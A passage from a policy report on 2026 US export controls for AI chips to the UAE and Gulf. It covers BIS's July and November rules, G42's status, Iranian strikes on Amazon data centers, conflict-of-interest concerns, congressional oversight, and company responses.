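Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 GB300s to G42 for a data center in Abu Dhabi. Before July 10, the exporter had to apply to BIS for a license and wait for a decision. Now it needs no license if the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the chips, and all end users are on the list with approval for chips. G42 qualifies in both roles. Shipping agents and intermediate buyers do not have to be on the list. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and does not require G42 to report how it uses them.

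Nvidia must still check Part 744 of the export regulations, which requires a license for certain dangerous uses and users, such as weapons programs and companies on the US government's blacklist. A place on the July list does not override these controls. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that an exporter can break the rules without being certain of a violation, because "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

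The exemption may not cover the whole G42 group. BIS approved every subsidiary of the eight American companies, but within the G42 group it named only G42, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, therefore appears to need separate approval to receive chips for its own use, though probably not just to provide the building.

If Oracle's Emirati subsidiary orders the same 10,000 chips for Stargate UAE, it doesn't need a license either. BIS does not have to list the subsidiary by name, and Oracle's approval has no end date. Steptoe points out that the subsidiary can also use STA for other equipment, which G42 can't do.

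An Emirati bank that wants 500 chips for its own server room isn't on the list, so the exporter still needs a license even though the UAE is now in A:5. Buying used chips from G42 would also require a license, because it is a transfer within the country. The approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors, so chips for the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC would require a license as well.

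The bank can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to announce the result. But renting computing from G42 or Microsoft would be simpler. BIS has traditionally treated such rental as a service, not an export of the chips, so a customer can use a listed company's chips without being on the list. A Chinese company could use chips it can't buy in the same way.

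### G42's deadline and the promise to MGX

G42 and Core42 have their approval only until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In the explanation that precedes the regulation, BIS wrote that if the two companies fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself is stricter. It ends both approvals on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would need BIS to act even if it had become a U.S. company.

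Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". G42 could incorporate in the United States, move its headquarters there or sell most of its shares to Americans. According to the Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of the company. But if G42 sold shares that carried few votes, Americans could hold most of its value while Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, still controlled it.

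Becoming American could also make G42 a more attractive target. The IRGC's April threat extended to the IT facilities of any company with American shareholders. The added risk may be small, because G42 was already on a list of possible targets.

The deadline comes early in the campus's construction. The two finished buildings can hold about 70,000 chips, and G42's earlier license already covered half that number. Companies like G42 can now legally buy "millions of AI chips", as Just Security wrote in July, but a million chips would need nearly 3 gigawatts, and the campus will have far less than that by April. BIS will therefore have to decide on G42's status again before the company can install most of the chips it wants.

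This gives Washington more influence over G42 than the word "license-free" implies. No similar deadline applies to the American companies, which were to receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips, according to press reports in 2025.

BIS treated MGX differently, writing that it "intends to favorably review" applications to send semiconductors and servers to the company in the UAE. That sentence is in the explanation but not in the regulation, so MGX still needs a license for each transaction and BIS could refuse one. The promise is valuable, though, because it gives MGX near certainty about a decision that can otherwise take months. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX.

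### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release for the rule, gives two military reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war with Iran. The rule itself credits the UAE with a "key role" in the operation but does not describe that role.

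BIS also cited economic reasons, noting that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. The UAE had also "reaffirmed" its promise to match its own AI projects with investment in American ones. On the risk of diversion, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and noted that the bureau stations an export control officer there.

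The UAE presented the decision differently. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026), from the UAE's ambassador in Washington, mentions cooperation under six American presidents and a $23.8 billion American trade surplus, but not the war. The UAE had good reason not to publicize a military role against a neighbor that was still firing at it.

Most of BIS's reasons show that the UAE is a valuable ally, and only the ones about trade controls bear on whether the chips will be secure there. Michael Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's partnership in the war did not necessarily show that it could "keep a data center secure".

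The reasons for the rule also reverse Steven Cook's insurance argument, in which the UAE hosts American computing and gets help in a war in return. The UAE instead helped in an American war and got easier access to chips.

### What officials said about protecting data centers

Neither the rule nor the press release mentions the strikes on Amazon, air defense for data centers or where companies should build them. The closest either comes is a sentence in the Federal Register about security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, that the approved American companies can bring in under STA for data centers in the UAE. These cameras help guards see intruders at night and might detect an approaching drone, but they can't stop it.

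The rule could improve protection indirectly, because the Emirati armed forces can now receive some military equipment without a license. But the State Department controls exports of major weapons, including interceptor missiles, under separate regulations. Steptoe notes that the department had not published a similar exemption for the UAE.

BIS could have set stricter conditions, such as approving only companies that kept spare capacity outside the Gulf or divided their chips among several sites. Such conditions had some precedent. Morgan Lewis reports that earlier chip authorizations came with physical security requirements, which were probably aimed at theft and tampering. The July rule contains no equivalent to those requirements.

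Defense, State and Energy officials normally review license applications for sensitive exports. When BIS adds companies to the list, however, it is required to consult only the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense Department therefore has no formal part in these decisions, although it is the agency best placed to judge whether a site can survive an Iranian attack. In an August 5 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the three departments had helped analyze the risks of the UAE's new status.

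In the White House's best-known comment on the strikes, its AI adviser, David Sacks, told a Washington conference in March that fears of Emirati chips being diverted to China were "bogus". He cited the bombing as evidence. If the UAE's data centers were serving China, he said, "I don't think they would be getting bombed right now by Iran" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

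Sacks's argument is weak on Chinese access because the confirmed strikes in the UAE hit Amazon's buildings, not G42's, and Iran probably knows little about who rents servers in either company's buildings. The argument is even weaker on physical exposure because it assumes that Iran bombed the data centers for serving American interests, which is the risk that had worried the critics.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was asked that week about the two countries' AI partnership. He called its work "even more meaningful" in light of the war and praised the UAE's courage. In the remarks Combs reports, he did not explain how the partners would keep the computing safe.

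Secretary of State Marco Rubio made broader promises when he toured the Gulf in June. In Kuwait he said that U.S. dealings with Iran would not undermine allies' security, according to Reuters' *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026). He repeated the pledge the next day in Bahrain, where Iranian attacks had knocked out Amazon's cloud region. Lee (2026) explains in *Rubio hails US-Gulf Arab unity despite that region's persistent concerns* that he was trying to reassure governments that feared being left out of the negotiations with Iran. The joint statement that followed dealt with Iran's nuclear program, the Strait of Hormuz and the conditions for economic relief.

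Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* interprets Rubio's tour as a sign that chips and data centers have become central to the relationship. That may be true, but a company can't tell from a general pledge on Gulf security whether American forces would defend its building.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, but his prepared remarks (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) do not mention the UAE. The rule, the press release and the main news reports about them include no response from the Defense Department or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to critics' concerns about physical exposure. No direct official response has come to light, though one may exist in a briefing or hearing that drew little coverage.

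### The Trump family's ties to G42's owner

Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and also has a large stake in a Trump family business. In an August 19 letter to Lutnick, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote that Trump's sons co-founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024, and that Tahnoon bought 49 percent of it days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They added that the public learned of the purchase only a year later, from the Wall Street Journal, after Trump had agreed to the Abu Dhabi campus and BIS had given G42 its first license.

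The stake cost about half a billion dollars. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite reporting that the Trump family received about $187 million from the sale. Warren, citing Trump's financial disclosure, has said that he himself made $263 million in connection with it. The president's gain is larger than his whole family's, so the figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different payments or periods.

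Separately, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital coin issued by World Liberty and meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of such a coin normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year as long as nobody redeemed the coins.

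The White House has denied any conflict of interest. In February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a statement that there was none because Trump's assets are in a trust his children manage. This is a weak answer, because two of his children co-founded World Liberty and Trump can still profit from it. Kessler testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. According to the August 19 letter, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

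CNBC notes that nothing in the rule shows that the payments influenced it, though a government document would be unlikely to mention such influence. The timing is suspicious, but there are other plausible explanations. The administration had favored selling chips to the Gulf since early 2025, the UAE had supported it in a war, and eight American companies also benefited from the rule. G42's earlier treatment also does not look like a simple purchase of favors, since the company waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for a license covering 35,000 chips, well short of the 100,000 a year it had reportedly sought.

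The promise to MGX is harder to explain as general policy, because it favors one investment company without a stated reason. The public evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest, but not that the administration would have decided differently without it.

### What the United States got in return

Andrew Leber, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment criticized the rule in Just Security soon after its publication, writing that it was "not clear what the United States got in return". The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

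The press release largely supports them. The UAE reaffirmed investments it had promised in 2025, and it had already given its support in the war. The one new concession is the reported plan to make G42 American. Leber and his coauthors accept that this would give Washington greater oversight of the company, but the plan's value depends on the definition that BIS left out.

A defender of the rule could reply that rewarding an ally has value in itself. Iran had fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE, and other governments were watching how Washington treated a country that had taken its side. This is a reasonable argument for rewarding the UAE, but a weaker one for doing so with chips, because the United States could have offered air defense or trade benefits without adding to the computing within Iran's reach.

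Leber and his coauthors object that the rule will encourage companies to build critical infrastructure "within easy range of drone and missile strikes". Eleven days after the rule took effect, Iran said it had hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. The rule does not require anyone to build in the UAE, and Leber and his coauthors doubt that building there will be economical while the war continues. But BIS removed a barrier to building in the Gulf while the physical risk was rising, and did not limit how much frontier compute American companies could place there.

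Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf countries. Leber and his coauthors doubt that a rule favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last. Extending the same terms to more countries would bring more American computing into the region and leave Washington with less to offer the next time it wanted something.

### What oversight remains

BIS used to oversee the chips through export licenses. It attached security and reporting requirements to G42's first purchase and could have added others to the next one. A listed company doesn't need a license, so BIS can no longer impose requirements through one. The rule probably loosens the conditions on earlier shipments too, because the export regulations generally release a buyer from license conditions once the same goods no longer need a license.

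According to Leber and his coauthors, the rule ended limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses. They add that model weights may be harder to protect from theft, since American officials have less information about the sites and less authority over them. But they overstate the rule's effect when they write that G42 can now build some of the world's largest data centers "at home and abroad". The rule covers only chips in the UAE, and even before July BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for a G42 site in a country such as France.

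Kamlager-Dove and Meeks make a related complaint that BIS upgraded the UAE without evidence that the country had cut off technology cooperation with China. They overstate the change by saying that D:3 and D:4 countries are under American arms embargoes. Embargoed countries are in group D:5, and the United States has sold the UAE weapons for decades. Their request for evidence is still fair, because BIS asserted that Emirati controls were good without publishing an assessment of them.

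Part 744 still forbids unlicensed exports for the most dangerous uses and users, and BIS can remove a company from the list. It could do so quickly, because it issued the July rule without a public comment period and could issue another the same way. A future administration that distrusted the UAE could therefore easily reverse the rule, though it could not easily recover chips already delivered.

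G42 has also promised to monitor itself. In February, two days before the war, Helberg told Congress that the company would track its chips cryptographically and verify its end users (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He said this could give American officials "total transparency" about who used G42's clusters in the UAE. If the system works as he described, it could reveal more than occasional inspections would. But Helberg called it voluntary, and G42 could weaken or abandon it without breaking a license condition.

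Part 744 does not fully replace license conditions because it depends on what someone knows. A license can require G42 to identify its customers before they use the chips, but under Part 744 the exporter or BIS usually has to discover a forbidden user first. Freifeld quotes no official on how BIS would find such users, but a former Commerce Department official told her that there would "no longer be room for debate" within the administration over sales to companies like G42. Supporters would count that as a gain in speed, but officials at other agencies also lose the chance to object to a particular shipment.

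BIS has few people to discover violations. Four days after the rule took effect, Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than its staff could handle. It had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad. He asked for 65, and for the enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million. The additional staff would make the remaining controls more credible, but BIS had stopped requiring the licenses before it knew whether Congress would fund them.

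In November, BIS tightened its controls again with an interim rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as BIS's first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

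## Chinese access to Gulf data centers and the response in Congress

The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centers. That use would remain a concern even if Iran never fired at the Gulf again, and Congress has paid much more attention to it than to the strikes on Amazon. But there is far less public evidence that China has gained anything from Gulf data centers than that Iran can damage them.

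### Which safeguard addresses which risk

| Risk | How it could happen in the Gulf | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A buyer resells chips or ships them on to China | Export licenses, inspections, tracking of each chip's location |
| Remote access | A Chinese company rents chips, perhaps through an intermediary | Checks on who owns each customer, monitoring of large computing jobs |
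| Theft of model weights | A hacker or an employee copies the weights | Encryption, limits on staff access, keeping the best models elsewhere |

These safeguards don't substitute for one another. Counting the chips doesn't show who rents them, and a dishonest technician could still steal a model's weights even if every customer had been checked. A trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

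Earlier American rules tried to cover all of these risks. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End User authorization, which lets approved data centers import chips without separate licenses if they adopt certain security measures. The BIS AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on model weights that would have given the US government a say over where companies kept the weights of some advanced closed models, though it could not have prevented theft.

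BIS never enforced that control. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule removed the export classification for weights. No American export control aimed at model weights now prevents a company from keeping its best model in Abu Dhabi. Protection against theft depends mostly on the company's own security.

### What is known about G42 and Humain

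Some of G42's past links to China are well established, including its use of Chinese hardware and its stake in ByteDance. In 2023 it publicly renounced its Chinese ties and broke with Huawei.

The break may not have been complete. Control of the ByteDance stake passed to another investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42. Just Security suggests that G42's "reported ties to Huawei" may explain the State Department's hesitation over chip exports in 2025, and refers to warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's broader relationship with China. Its article doesn't describe the Huawei ties or say when they existed, so outsiders can't assess the allegation.

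No public evidence shows that G42 or Humain passed controlled chips to China, let a Chinese company use them in breach of a license, or had an American model's weights stolen. This is only mildly reassuring, because G42 received its first chips under the 2025 agreement in the spring of 2026 and has had little time to misuse them, and because the theft of weights may never be noticed.

According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centers and equipped phone networks in four Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and have sold AI governance tools there. Much of that infrastructure still operates. A Huawei router that carries encrypted traffic to an American data center could reveal who communicates with the site and how much, but it does not give China the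 use of the data center's chips.

Elizabeth Dent, a senior fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argues in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) that China could gain access to Gulf data centers through contractors, cloud customers or connected hardware and software, with or without the Gulf partner's knowledge. She wants independent verification of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships because she considers diplomatic assurances insufficient. She sees a similar problem in Saudi Arabia because it still works with both American and Chinese technology companies.

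Dent describes opportunities for Chinese access but no known case of it. Her call for verification is still persuasive because G42's tracking of its own chips has been voluntary since the July rule.

### The Nvidia affair

Dent links the Gulf to the scandal that preceded the November rule, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an alleged affair with a Chinese spy. Less than this has been established. In a letter of November 11, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote that Huang had publicly acknowledged a close personal relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024.

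The more serious claims come from press reports that the senators cite. According to those reports, the executive worked for Chinese intelligence and may have passed on information about Nvidia's technology, and the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department had begun its own inquiry, which reportedly moved to the Justice Department and changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) also describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

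None of these claims involves a Gulf data center, but they raise doubts about Nvidia and the American officials who would have to notice a problem there. Nvidia is the main supplier to both G42 and Humain, and exporters have to judge whether a customer is likely to break the rules. If the reports are right, senior American officials knew of the concerns about Megaspeed and did not stop the sales.

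### The rule of November 19

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, a position it confirmed in 2014. Exporters still needed a license, however, to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, as BIS told them in guidance of May 31, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

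Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". The requirement covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China, and it also applies to indirect access. If a data center starts serving such companies after it receives the chips, its owner or operator must get the license.

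BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its standard measure of a chip's computing speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or a few hundred GB300s. G42 would cross it by renting Chinese companies about 1 percent of the 35,000 chips covered by its November 2025 license. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up access across linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system. Dispersing the Abu Dhabi campus would therefore probably not raise the threshold.

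A Chinese company could still train a substantial model below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that it trained its 2024 model V3 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A cluster of 750 H100s would provide that much in just over five months. The resulting model would be far behind the best models of late 2026, but a company could train a larger one by renting from several unconnected operators.

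Another weakness is the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for social media users. A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to check what the customer is running as well as who the customer is.

BIS will review license applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on shipments. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a presumption of denial for exports to buyers with Chinese parent companies, even those outside China. Data centers that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

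The rule tries to prevent diversion by requiring licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk. It exempts chips sent to American companies or their subsidiaries in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments. No Gulf country is on the list. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia already required licenses, but because the list omits the UAE, exporters can send chips to G42 without a license, while they now need one for most companies in Singapore.

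### What the rule means for approved UAE recipients

The approved companies in the UAE can still receive chips without a license, but they almost certainly can't rent large numbers of them to Chinese customers without one. The new control covers data centers "wherever located" and is in Part 744 of the export regulations, which applies even to companies on the July list. BIS's summary of the rule mentions an exception for recommender systems but does not mention the UAE.

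Nvidia could send G42 10,000 GB300s for Emirati customers without a license. If G42 later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, it would have to apply to BIS first. Microsoft or Oracle would have to do the same for a data center in Abu Dhabi, because the rule's exemption for American companies covers only shipments to the five listed countries.

The November control partly closes the gap left in July, when the license conditions on Chinese remote access lapsed, according to Just Security. If so, the gap lasted a little over four months, during which G42 had few chips to rent. BIS never published the old conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the new limit is stricter. But a license could require G42 to report its customers, whereas the new control applies only when someone knows, or should know, that Chinese companies will get more computing than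 the threshold allows.

Dent calls the rule a major but incomplete step forward. She argues that Gulf operators must be able to detect restricted users who come through intermediaries, and to verify their customers' ownership and affiliations. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, but a new company in Dubai with a local director may not reveal who is paying it. The law covers such a customer, but it is hard to find with the small enforcement staff that BIS's head described to Congress in July.

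BIS has one strong threat against the UAE. It warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a downgrade in their export control status, so the UAE could lose the favored position it gained in July. The administration may be reluctant to carry out this threat against a wartime partner. In the same month, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that the UAE, Qatar and Israel were deepening their AI cooperation with Washington.

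The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and the wording suggests that the White House did not leave the response to the Commerce Department. It also raises a question about who will enforce the policy, although BIS will decide the license applications.

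### What Congress did after the strikes

The main legislative proposal on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, predates the war. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 for the bill, which aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in the cloud. It had not become law by November, when BIS made a similar change by regulation. A later administration could undo the regulation more easily than it could undo a law.

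After March, members of Congress addressed the Gulf mostly through letters and demands for records. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports that on July 10 Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the UAE rule and its security risks. Two weeks later, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic members, announced that she was using a legal power to demand information about the enforcement of chip controls on China. She was probably relying on the 2018 export control law, which lets a committee's senior minority member request licensing records.

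The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that on December 3 Congress was still weighing chip controls in the annual defense bill.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Main concern | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Remote Access Security Act | China | Passed the House |
| July 10 | Warren's call for Lutnick to testify | National security, conflicts of interest | Request made |
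| July 14 | House hearing with the head of BIS | Enforcement budget, conflicts of interest | Held |
| July 23 | Warren's demand for export control records | China | Demand made |
| August 5 | Warren's letter on the UAE's new status | Security review of the decision | Sent |
| August 19 | Kamlager-Dove and Meeks's letter to Lutnick | Conflicts of interest, China | Sent |
| November 11 | Warren and Coons's letter on Nvidia | China | Sent, with a reply due November 17 |
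| December | Chip controls in the defense bill | China | Under negotiation |

None of these actions was mainly about the risk of physical attack. Warren came closest in August, when she asked whether the Defense Department had helped assess the UAE's new status. Committees that oversee export controls are used to asking who gets a chip, and no committee is obviously responsible for whether a private data center abroad can survive an attack.

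### What Democratic majorities could do without Trump

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They could vote to reverse the July rule or cap the number of chips in the Gulf, but Trump could veto either measure, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by well over two-thirds, so a bill limited to Chinese access would have a better chance than one about the Trump family's business. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins must be reintroduced.

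Their most useful new power is the subpoena. Warren and Meeks are the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee BIS and would normally become chairs. As chairs, they could compel Lutnick to testify and demand G42's license conditions, the analysis behind the UAE's upgrade and records of contacts with the president's family. The administration could refuse and fight the subpoenas in court, which might take years, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials for contempt.

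Hearings could have some influence on whether BIS extends G42's license-free status, which otherwise ends on April 6, 2027. The new chairs will have about three months before then to press BIS on what it means for G42 to "become" an American company. If questions about G42's owners go unanswered in public, an extension would be harder to defend.

The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees to the Commerce Department. Congress decides whether BIS gets the larger enforcement budget it requested, though withholding the money would leave fewer people to detect Chinese customers. By custom, leaders of the foreign affairs committees can delay major arms sales unless the administration overrides them. If they delayed sales of interceptors to make the UAE more open about China, they would also make its data centers easier for Iran to hit.

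## How Amazon, OpenAI and other companies responded

While Congress concentrated on China, American companies had to decide whether to keep building within range of Iranian attacks. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia all stayed, and none has publicly cancelled a Gulf project because of the war. But much of what they announced after March repeated older promises, and the new computing capacity was small compared with the 2025 plans.

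### Amazon's losses

Amazon's advice to customers became more urgent as the damage grew. On March 1 it told them to use its undamaged data centers in the UAE. According to CSIS, it later advised them to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that by the end of April Amazon "strongly" recommended this to customers in the UAE. The advice was sound, and Amazon kept earning money from customers that moved from the UAE to its data centers elsewhere, such as in Frankfurt.

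Amazon gave up some revenue by waiving a full month of usage charges in the two damaged regions, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026). It later suspended billing there. SOURCE // NEWS gives an estimate of $150 million for the March waiver, though the figure did not come from Amazon. If it is right, the waiver cost a little over 1 percent of AWS's monthly revenue.

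The best evidence on the cost of the physical damage is Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to investors. Amazon recorded $447 million of "other operating expense", which included the damaged data centers along with write-downs of other assets and similar charges, but it gave no separate figure for the data centers. The same category came to $308 million a year earlier, when there was no war damage, so the strikes may have cost Amazon much less than $447 million. They could have cost more only if gains elsewhere in the category offset part of the loss.

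Amazon could easily absorb even the whole $447 million expense category, since AWS earned that much in operating income about every three days. But that figure covers a quarter that ended on March 31, before the Bahrain region lost its second zone. The damaged sites were also ordinary cloud facilities, while Stargate UAE would cost $30 billion, 67 times as much as the expense category.

### Amazon's plans in Saudi Arabia

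Amazon kept its largest Saudi project, which will be its first cloud region in the country. At the end of August, it announced that the region was on track to open in December 2026, so by its own account the war had not pushed the opening past the 2026 target it set in 2025. It still planned to invest more than $5.3 billion. About two weeks after the announcement, Amazon gave up on restoring some customers' data in Bahrain and the UAE.

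The $5.3 billion is for a general cloud region, although CSIS describes it as a commitment to an AI hub in Riyadh. The AI hub is a separate plan, in which Amazon and the Saudi company Humain said in May 2025 that they would invest more than $5 billion.

The hub's first stage looks modest. In August Amazon promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028 as part of what it called an "expanded" collaboration. In November 2025 Amazon and Humain had spoken of up to 150,000 chips, which would need about 430 megawatts at 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, more than eight times what Amazon has now promised. Amazon's own Trainium chips draw less power than Nvidia's, which would narrow the gap, and more capacity could follow after 2028. The war is one possible reason for the slow start. Another is that Humain needs American licenses for its chips.

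Amazon has a commercial reason to build in Saudi Arabia even if it considers the risk high, because some customers there must keep their data inside the country. It had also announced its Saudi region in March 2024, so it had probably spent or committed much of the money before the first strike. The 50 megawatts for Humain are better evidence of how Amazon views the risk, because it announced that figure after Iran had put two of its regions out of service.

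### OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI told Reuters in September that Stargate UAE was making good progress, but did not discuss the danger to the campus. According to The Straits Times, two people familiar with the project confirmed that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The location was not publicly known until Iran showed it in the April video.

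OpenAI's next public step was to find customers in the UAE. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, and the company signed four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

| Partner | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | AI that helps officials check permit and certificate applications |
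| Mubadala, a sovereign investor, and G42's subsidiary Inception42 | AI for finding investments and assessing their risk |
| Inception42 | Five years of supplying OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools |
| ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's oil company, and G42 | Use of OpenAI Frontier, a product for running AI agents |

*ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ADNOC expects to be the first energy company to use Frontier. These deals are mainly contracts to use OpenAI's models. They give Stargate UAE likely customers but don't commit OpenAI to a second stage of the campus. Checking food import permits needs only a tiny part of 200 megawatts.

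The government project is already in use for food imports. It runs on chips inside the UAE, through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's local inference service. Those chips must be somewhere other than Stargate UAE, whose first buildings were still unfinished in November. The service needs a copy of a model's weights in the country, so OpenAI has already accepted some risk of theft in the Gulf. That risk is less serious if the model is old or small, because such a model is worth much less to a thief than OpenAI's best.

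Running the models locally could also make it harder to recover from an attack, because data laws may stop OpenAI from moving the work abroad. The harm to food permitting would be limited, since officials make the final decisions and could go back to checking the rules themselves. An oil company that had handed much of its daily work to AI agents would have a harder time.

### Gulf money in American AI companies

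OpenAI may also want Emirati capital. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) relays reports that regional funds are discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. The round would be close in size to the full price of Stargate UAE. The talks could fail, and no public information shows that an investment would depend on where OpenAI builds.

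Gulf investors were important to the American AI industry before the war. The Emirati fund MGX was a founding partner in the wider Stargate program alongside OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. CSIS estimates that by early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together pledged about $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, though the three governments may never spend all of it.

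Gulf money gives American companies a reason to speak carefully about the region. Sheikh Tahnoon, whose company G42 is building OpenAI's campus, also chairs MGX, which helps finance OpenAI's data centers in the United States. If Altman said publicly that Abu Dhabi was too dangerous for his best chips, he would offend a partner in both projects. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he considers the site safe.

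OpenAI has sources of money outside the Gulf. Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more in shares under certain conditions. The full $50 billion would be well above the reported Gulf round. OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion agreement for Amazon's cloud services by $100 billion over eight years. It can probably do without any single Gulf fund, but it spends so much on computing that it has reason to keep every large investor interested.

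Amazon lost data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and through its investment it now owns part of a company that plans to run a much larger site in the same area.

Investment can also create leverage, though critics mostly warned about the leverage from chips on Gulf soil. A fund has the most influence before it invests, because it can still withdraw. Once it owns shares, it loses money if it harms the company. The influence may also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. The war cut Gulf oil and gas exports, and CSIS warns that Gulf capital could slow or go elsewhere if governments there decide that partnership with the United States has made them less safe. An American company that counted on this money could then suffer from the war even if it owned no buildings in the region.

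### Microsoft's $10 billion

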